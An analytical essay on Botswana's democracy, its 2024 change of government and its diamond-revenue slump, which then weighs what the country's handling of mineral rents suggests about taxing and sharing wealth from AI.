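The Botswana Democratic Party (BDP) governed from independence in 1966 until 2024. From the 1990s on, Kenneth Good, a political scientist at the University of Botswana, argued that the country was not the model democracy its admirers described. In his view, elections and courts were real, but a small elite held power through a presidency that was too powerful, and faced little risk of losing it. He called this "authoritarian liberalism", and his criticism is often summed up as a charge of soft authoritarianism.

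Parliament chooses the president, and since 1998 the vice-president has succeeded automatically when a president steps down. Three presidents in a row retired about eighteen months before an election, so each successor could campaign from office. The president's office also controlled the state broadcaster and the government newspaper. The electoral system also favoured the ruling BDP, because the candidate with the most votes in a constituency wins the seat and the opposition was usually divided. In 2014 the BDP won 37 of 57 elected seats with less than half the vote.

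Good's own deportation became part of his evidence. In 2005 he and Ian Taylor wrote a paper criticising the way presidents handed over power, and President Festus Mogae had Good deported on grounds of national security. Botswana's courts let the decision stand, but in 2010 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that the government had violated his rights. In 2003 Taylor had held up Botswana's competent state as an example to poor countries. That view is consistent with his later criticism, since a state that builds roads well can still be intolerant of critics.

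Defenders reply that parliament and an independent judiciary did restrain the executive, as the Institute for Security Studies argues. They can also point to the reforms that followed the 1994 election, in which the opposition won 13 of 40 seats. Within a few years the government lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, created an independent electoral commission and limited presidents to two terms. The BDP was therefore accountable to voters when it felt threatened, but this kind of accountability mainly helps groups large enough to threaten a government.

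Botswana's government has been less accountable to the San, the hunter-gatherer peoples who lived in the region before the Tswana. Between 1997 and 2005 it moved most of the San living in the Central Kalahari Game Reserve to settlements outside it. Officials said they wanted to protect wildlife and provide services. Campaigners suspected that the government wanted the land for diamonds, but this remains unproven. In 2006 the High Court ruled that the government had unlawfully deprived the residents of their land. The government then interpreted the ruling as narrowly as it could, letting only the people named in the case return freely. The judges were independent enough to rule against the state, but the San had few ways outside the courts to make it comply.

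### The 2024 election

Good's critics could never settle whether the BDP would leave office if it lost an election. *Democracy and Development* (2000), by Adam Przeworski and three co-authors, classified Botswana as a dictatorship for this reason. They did not count a country as a democracy until a ruling party had lost an election and handed over power.

The Botswana Democratic Party (BDP) lost power in the election of 30 October 2024, falling from 38 seats to 4. The Umbrella for Democratic Change, an opposition coalition led by the lawyer Duma Boko, won 36 of the 61 elected seats. President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded before the count was finished, and Boko took office two days after the vote. The seat totals exaggerate the swing in votes, since the coalition won about 37% of the vote and the BDP about 30%. The electoral system had protected the BDP for decades, but this time it worked against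 the party.

The election result shows that by 2024 the vote count was honest, and that neither the president nor the army was willing to overturn the outcome. This is strong evidence that the harsher versions of Good's charge were not true of Botswana by then.

Masisi's decision to leave office after losing in 2024 is much weaker evidence about earlier decades. Under the rule in *Democracy and Development*, a party that loses and leaves counts as democratic for its earlier years in power too, provided the electoral rules have not changed. That works as a convention for a dataset, but we cannot infer from Masisi's decision what Masire would have done if he had lost in 1984. The BDP was also unusually weak in 2024. Former president Ian Khama, Seretse Khama's son, had quarrelled with Masisi and was campaigning against the party, and the diamond money was running out. According to the IMF, minerals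 supplied 46% of government revenue in the financial year that ended in March 2023, and 7% two years later. A believer in the resource curse could argue that Botswana's voters removed their rulers only when the mineral revenue had nearly gone, and one election cannot rule that out.

### The slump and the budget

Lab-grown diamonds are chemically and physically identical to mined ones, and telling them apart takes special equipment. According to the IMF, producers made fewer than a million carats of rough lab-grown stones for jewellery around 2015 and were expected to make 25 million in 2025. Their wholesale prices have fallen by 90% since 2019. A one-carat natural diamond sells for about $4,220 and a lab-grown one for $800. At three carats, the prices are $55,255 and $3,735. Chinese demand for natural stones fell at the same time, and in 2025 the United States put a 15% tariff on Botswana's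 exports.

Botswana's mines produced 25.1 million carats in 2023 and 17.9 million in 2024. The economy shrank by 2.8% in 2024 and another 0.7% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Botswana central bank governor urges structural reforms to diversify economy* (2026). Those recessions were mild for a country whose main industry had lost more than a quarter of its output, but the budget suffered much more. The table gives the IMF's figures as a percentage of GDP. The last row is its projection from November 2025.

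| Year to end of March | Mineral revenue | Customs union receipts | Total revenue | Spending | Budget balance | Public debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13.3 | 5.4 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| 2024 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 28.2 | 32.4 | −4.3 | 22.5 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 33.2 | −7.1 | 33.1 |
| 2026 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 24.1 | 32.9 | −8.8 | 40.7 |

Mineral revenue fell by more than 11% of GDP in two years. Botswana's share of the import duties it pools with South Africa and three other countries made up for nearly half of the loss. The government raised spending as a share of GDP and borrowed to cover the shortfall. It also fell behind on payments to suppliers, and two rating agencies downgraded its debt. According to Botswana Daily News, the finance minister, Ndaba Gaolathe, expected in February 2026 that debt would reach 38.77% of GDP by the end of March, just under the legal limit of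 40%. The IMF projected that debt would approach 60% of GDP by 2030 without further reforms.

Botswana had saved for this kind of emergency, but most of the savings were already gone. The government's account at the central bank, which includes its claim on the Pula Fund, peaked at 37.2 billion pula in 2014, according to Botswana Daily News' *Botswana faces rising debt risks and reserve pressures* (2026). In August 2024, about a year into the slump, it stood at only 2.0 billion pula, according to the Bank of Botswana's *Statement of Financial Position* (2025). The government had legally spent most of the money covering years of deficits, including during the pandemic.

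The rest of the Pula Fund belongs to the central bank's foreign reserves, and the slump did cut into those. The whole fund fell from P50.9 billion in August 2024 to P26.3 billion a year later. By the end of June 2026 it had recovered to P30.8 billion (about $2.2 billion), of which the government's share was P2.6 billion, according to the Bank of Botswana's *Statement of Financial Position* (2026). Part of the fall occurred because the bank moved money from the fund to its more liquid reserves in 2025, as Botswana Daily News' *Foreign exchange reserves decline by P0.7 billion* (2026) explains. Total reserves fell by only about 1.5% that year, partly because the government was also borrowing abroad.

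Some of the fund reached the budget indirectly. When the bank sells shares at a profit, the gain counts as income, and the bank pays most of its income to the government. *BoB's record P7 billion payout to govt came at a cost* (Manenye, 2026) reports that the 2025 payment was a record P7.3 billion, much of it from asset sales. "We are not celebrating this because we have sold our stock," the bank's chief financial officer said. The fund's dividend income had more than halved.

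The budget outlook has since improved. In September 2026 Gaolathe forecast a deficit of 3.1% of GDP for the year to March 2027, citing spending restraint and more money than expected from the central bank (Reuters, *Botswana sharply reduces budget deficit forecast on revenue boost from central bank*, 2026). The economy is also growing again. However, the recovery depends on diamonds, and the IMF has just cut its 2026 growth forecast from 4.4% to 3% (Masendu, *A recovery carved from a single stone*, 2026).

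### A bigger stake in De Beers

On 9 November 2026 Boko told parliament that Botswana would double its stake in De Beers from 15% to 30%. Anglo American, the mining company that owns the other 85%, has been trying to sell its stake since 2024. Boko endorsed a bid from a consortium led by Gareth Penny, a former De Beers chief executive. The deal would make Botswana the largest shareholder, but the parties have not completed it (Motseta 2026, *Diamond-rich Botswana says it will increase its stake in De Beers*). Namibia and Angola would also take part, and Penny says that Oman's government is involved (IDEX Online, *Botswana will Double De Beers Stake to 30%*).

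The stake is smaller than Boko once wanted. In September 2025 he sought control of De Beers, calling it "a matter of economic sovereignty", Nairametrics (2025) reported. He argues that Botswana supplies about 70% of De Beers's diamonds but has little say in how the company sells them. According to Daily Investor, he blames poor marketing for much of the slump and thinks natural stones would recover if Botswana had more influence over the marketing. His argument has some merit, because Botswana would lose the most if natural diamonds lost their prestige, and another owner might cut the advertising budget.

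Critics think the timing is terrible. Stoddard (2026) warns in *Botswana is gambling with its future by raising its stake* that the purchase puts the country's investment-grade credit rating at risk while demand looks bleak. In *Botswana*, Fabricius (2026) calls the decision counter-intuitive after years of advice to diversify. IMF staff had cautioned against a larger stake a year earlier because of the state of the budget and the country's dependence on diamonds.

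The critics have the stronger argument. Botswana already collects royalties, taxes and dividends from its mines, which all fall when diamond prices fall. Shares in De Beers would fall at the same time, so buying more of them would add to the risk that the Pula Fund's foreign assets were supposed to offset. Botswana would also gain only limited influence, because the other shareholders would still hold 70% and could outvote it unless the deal gave it special rights. At a low enough price, the purchase could still be worthwhile as a bet on a recovery, but it would not protect Botswana against another slump.

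### How far diversification failed

Botswana has been trying to reduce its reliance on diamonds for decades, with some success in terms of output. Diamonds made up about 40% of the economy around 2000 and more recently about a quarter. In 2024 mineral output fell by 24%, while the rest of the economy grew by 2.8%. The recession would have been many times worse if Botswana had produced only diamonds.

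Exports and public revenue changed much less. Diamonds have historically brought in 70% or more of export earnings and a third of government revenue, by Fabricius's figures. Some of the new activity also depended heavily on diamonds. Botswana persuaded De Beers to move its rough-diamond sales from London to Gaborone in 2013, which brought skilled work to the capital. But diamond trading fell by 34% in 2024, along with mining. Many other firms depend on government contracts, so activity outside mining also suffered when the government held back spending and paid its bills late. allAfrica's *Botswana* (2026) describes ending this reliance on the state as the immediate challenge.

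Botswana is landlocked and has only about two and a half million people, so manufacturers face high transport costs and a small home market. Those obstacles were not the government's fault, but the IMF also blames repeated delays in cutting deficits and reforming the economy. Onkabetse Gwamulumba, general manager of Stencil Technologies, blames bureaucratic leakages and badly run projects, according to Keaketswe (2026), in *Botswana*. Steady diamond income covered the cost of these failures for a long time, which is a mild form of the resource curse.

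Botswana is still an exception to the resource curse despite the slump. It avoided both a long decline like Zambia's and wars over minerals like those in Angola and Sierra Leone. Its total output fell by about 3.5% over two years, and the government changed hands peacefully during that time. Its people still have the schools, roads and clinics that diamonds paid for. But the slump has disproved the stronger claim that Botswana had used its diamonds to build an economy that could do without them.

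## Whether the Botswana case carries over to AI wealth

Botswana's state owned its diamonds from early on, which would be difficult to copy with AI. Other parts of its success, such as deciding before the income arrives who will get it, may be easier to copy. Few economists writing about AI have looked at Botswana, so most comparisons between its diamonds and AI are untested extrapolations.

### Who owns the rent

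De Beers could have walked away from negotiations with Botswana, but it would have had to leave the diamonds behind. This is a major reason the state could take about 95% of the mineral rent without driving the company out.

AI income goes to private companies first, and they can move much of it. Carvalho (2025) points out in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that an AI company's market power does not depend on where it operates, because customers anywhere can use its software over the cloud or download it. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) adds that companies' choices about licences, cloud contracts and the location of intellectual property affect which country can tax the profit. A data centre is harder to move, but it is a poorer source of lasting rent than a mine. Anyone with enough money can build another, so competition should push the return on it towards the ordinary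 level. Lasting rents are more likely to come from the models, or from chips that few companies can make.

The United States and China have more leverage than other countries because the leading AI companies keep their staff and much of their equipment there. The main obstacle for those two governments is probably political.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe how a government could in theory tax only the rent, using a cash-flow tax that lets a company deduct all of its investment immediately but none of its interest payments.

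Suppose the tax rate is 60%, and a company spends $100 million on a new model, on which its owners require a 5% return. The deduction saves the company $60 million in tax, so its owners put in only $40 million. If the model brings in $105 million a year later, they keep $42 million after tax, which is still a 5% return. If it brings in $150 million instead, the extra $45 million is rent. The owners keep $60 million and the government collects $90 million. Subtracting the $60 million the government gave up at the start, plus 5% interest, leaves it with a gain of $27 million, which is 60% of the rent.

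The government has in effect become a silent partner, much as Botswana is a partner in Debswana. But it also shares the losses, so a government that adopted this tax today would be sending money to unprofitable AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood note that governments find it hard to treat gains and losses equally in practice. They also warn that a high return may be a reward for risk. If nine out of ten AI companies fail, the survivor has to earn a great deal just to make the ten investments worthwhile, and a tax official who looks only at the survivor will overestimate the rent.

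A public stake avoids much of this measurement problem, because a shareholder gets part of whatever profit there is. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could use tax revenue to buy shares in AI companies, for example through a sovereign wealth fund. They see the shares partly as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations, the returns will be modest, but if it replaces workers, the shares should gain value just as income tax revenue falls. Botswana's De Beers shares don't offer this insurance, because they are unlikely to gain value when the country's diamond revenue falls.

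Botswana got half of the mines' profits in 1975 by bargaining over ore it already owned, whereas a fund that buys AI shares on the market pays a price that already includes the rent investors expect. The fund gains if AI does better than expected, but the earlier owners keep the value of the expected rent. To capture that too, a government would have to get the shares below the market price in return for something it controls, such as land, electricity or public data. Seizing them would look like expropriation, which is why Korinek and Lockwood consider one-off levies on existing wealth impractical. They also discuss windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share exceptional profits, but these promises are voluntary.

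*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* uses Norway's oil fund to argue that a capable state can turn concentrated rents into lasting public assets. Botswana's experience suggests that creating a fund is easier than keeping money in it. No rule limited withdrawals from the Pula Fund, and the government had spent most of its share of the money before the slump.

Most countries, probably including Botswana, will own neither the leading AI companies nor the chip makers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that pays AI rents to foreign owners, and assumes these rents equal about an eighth of the country's output. Such a country could tax the companies' local revenue or the licence fees that its businesses pay them. If the rent consisted entirely of licence fees, a 10% tax on them would raise about 1.25% of output. The country could also join an international agreement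 that gives a share of multinationals' profits to the countries where their customers are.

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing AI services when people buy them for their own use, which most governments could do through existing sales or value-added taxes. But if the seller adds the tax to its price, local users pay it and the rent still goes abroad. Botswana could bargain over its diamond mines, but a country that only buys AI can bargain only over access to its customers, which is worth much less to a company if the country is small.

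### Whether rulers still need people

The growth of Botswana's schools counts against the view that governments invest in people only to collect more tax. The number of secondary pupils grew about fortyfold in 24 years, even though the mines supplied much of the government's revenue and employed few people. The government could have left most of those children without a secondary education and lost little income.

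The best reply is that Botswana's rulers needed people for much more than tax, so diamond money weakened only one of their reasons to invest in them. They had to win elections. They also wanted to replace foreign officials, which required more graduates. Many politicians owned cattle and needed herders, vets and roads. Botswana had no army until 1977, so its early leaders could hardly have ruled by force.

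AI could weaken several of the conditions behind Botswana's success at once. Carvalho argues that AI and robots could end the mutual dependence between elites and everyone else, because neither production nor military strength would depend on population size. Elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs.

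Korinek and Lockwood's model shows how far the tax incentive could shrink. If labour receives a share s of national output, the most that a government can raise by taxing it, as a share of output, is

maximum labour tax revenue = s / (1 + εs)

where ε measures how strongly people cut back their work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when workers receive 60% of it, and less than 10% when they receive 10%. Output might grow enough to keep the amount in dollars from falling, but labour would still become a minor source of revenue.

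Korinek and Lockwood propose replacing much of the lost revenue with taxes on consumption. These taxes would raise money, but they might not give the government a new reason to invest in people. If most people lived on government payments, the taxes would only recover some of the money the government had paid out.

Of the ways a government depends on its citizens, voting is the hardest to automate. It probably accounts for much of Botswana's success, since a setback in the 1969 election led to the rural building programme. If votes alone can have this effect, democracies could keep paying for schools and pensions even after they lose the tax incentive to do so. But this works only if leaders who lose elections leave office. A president who wanted to ignore Botswana's 2024 election result would have needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and many of them might have refused. With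 automated forces, a president would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

### What came before the money

Botswana had elections, courts and a tradition of public assemblies before it had diamond income. It also transferred mineral rights to the state in 1967, about eight years before it secured half of the mines' profits. Established democracies similarly have institutions in place before large wealth from AI arrives, and several proposals depend on governments acting early. *Position* (2026) argues for a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. Citing the example of rentier states, it urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to do so.

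The Bangwato gave up their mineral rights before anyone knew how much the diamonds were worth, which probably made an agreement easier. That advantage is already disappearing with AI. Investors have put a price on AI companies' expected profits, so shareholders can estimate what a new tax would cost them and have the money to fight it. AI revenue is also growing much faster than Botswana's did. According to *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026), annualized revenue at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $44 billion in May 2026.

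### How long the rents might last

Botswana's planners knew the diamonds would run out, which gave them a reason to save. AI capital can keep growing, so the same reason may not apply. Korinek and Lockwood consider a distant future in which AI systems own all the capital and reinvest most of what they produce. The government has to decide how much of this growing stock to take for people each year. In their simplest model, the best tax rate on the stock equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. A higher rate would give people more at first but leave less capital to produce income for them later.

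But Botswana's mines still had diamonds when the slump came. Lab-grown stones had taken many of their customers, and the leading AI companies could similarly lose customers to cheaper models. Graylin argues that Chinese developers can give their models away and still make a profit, because training costs them about a tenth of what American companies spend. Most customers don't need the best model, so cheap ones would hold prices down. The benefits would go to the businesses that use AI and eventually to consumers.

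Graylin compares AI companies to Cisco, which sold equipment for the early internet. Cisco's shares lost more than 85% of their value after March 2000 and did not return to their peak until December 2025, even though the internet grew much as investors had expected. Investors can therefore lose money on a technology that succeeds, but the crash does not show that Cisco earned no rent, because a profitable company's shares can also crash if investors have paid too much for them.

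AI companies' revenue is growing quickly, but they have not yet shown that they can earn rents. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* notes that the leading labs lose money, and Graylin writes that even the labs' own forecasts put real profits three or four years away. The companies are investing heavily, so today's losses don't rule out large rents later. Much of their spending goes to chip suppliers and data-centre owners, some of whom may already be earning rents.

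Governments could also limit this competition by shutting cheap Chinese models out of their markets. That would protect the leading companies' rents, much as De Beers's cartel once kept diamond prices high.

Even if competition removed the rents, workers could still lose their jobs. Carvalho notes that the concentration of economic power depends on how well the leading companies are protected from competitors, but that elites could stop depending on people even without that protection. Governments could then lose most of their income tax revenue without gaining large AI rents to tax instead. Cheaper goods would help only people who still had some income.

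### How strong the evidence for a curse is

The analogy also depends on whether oil wealth makes countries less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no evidence that it does. Comparing oil states with other countries can mislead, because the oil states may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Haber and Menaldo therefore tracked how each country changed over time, using data going back to 1800. Among the 53 countries that relied on resources, higher resource income went with less democracy in only eight and with more democracy in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

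Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, used the same data and found a resource curse that began around 1980. They object that studying only countries with resources cannot show what would have happened to those countries without the resources. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

Andersen and Ross also point out that, for most of the period since 1800, few countries produced much oil and governments outside the West received little of the rent. In 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars. A handful of international companies controlled most of the trade until governments nationalised the industry or rewrote the contracts, mainly in the 1970s. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s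 to 98% by 1974.

Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate. The estimated effect of oil income is not enormous. In one version of the model, an additional $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, or by 4.7 points if the curse is assumed to begin in 1984 instead of 1980. Andersen and Ross think that government control of the oil rents explains the change, but say they cannot prove it.

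If they are right, it matters a great deal who holds the AI rents. While private companies keep them, governments do not get the independent income that seems to have helped oil dictators resist democracy. Heavy taxes or large public stakes would give governments that income. Capturing the rent for the state served Botswana well, but it also preceded the curse in the oil states. Botswana renegotiated with De Beers in 1975, in the middle of the wave of oil nationalisations.

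One difference is that Botswana already held competitive elections. Andersen and Ross cite research finding that oil keeps dictatorships in place but on average has no effect on democracies. That is a reason to worry less about AI revenue where voters can already remove the government, and more elsewhere.

These studies do not justify leaving the rents with companies. Before the 1970s, oil companies kept most of the rent from many poor countries, but the studies measure only how democratic the governments were, not how much power the companies had over them. That power is one of Carvalho's main concerns. An AI company that supplied essential software could threaten to cut off a whole country.

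The same research makes Botswana look less exceptional. Andersen and Ross note that recent studies link oil, but not other minerals, to fewer transitions to democracy. Botswana had diamonds rather than oil, and it had an elected government, so this evidence gives little reason to expect a political curse there.

Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the political curse is even narrower, occurring overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They say it disappears once they correct for the distortion caused by small states that happened to survive. They think that elsewhere oil may even have helped some new democracies last. If they are right, the history of oil gives less support to fears about AI. But Botswana would also have had less of a curse to escape, so its success would be a weaker guide to managing AI wealth.

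### What a single success can establish

In an online discussion of Drago and Laine's essays, a reader objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions prevent the resource curse. Drago replied by quoting earlier research, including a 1997 book by the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl. Karl argues that a government's sources of revenue shape the abilities it develops. Countries that depend on the same export should therefore develop similar states, unless they had built a substantial state before the export began.

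Drago's reply offers a plausible mechanism, but it doesn't solve the problem of comparing such different countries. Karl's exception fits Botswana, where Tswana leaders had been building states long before anyone found diamonds. Nigeria, which was equally poor in 1965, is a better comparison for Botswana than the Congo is for Norway. But Nigeria is far larger and exports oil, so institutions are not the only possible explanation for the difference.

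Selection is also a problem, because economists study Botswana for its success. If 40 poor countries discover minerals, and each independently has a 5% chance of managing them well, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Researchers would probably have a success like Botswana to study even if the next country's chance were still only 5%.

Botswana's success disproves the claim that a poor state living on minerals must neglect its people, but one case cannot show how often such states do well. Nor does it fully prove that a state living on AI wealth can do well, because Botswana's leaders always needed human voters and officials, and no country has yet had a government that could do without them.
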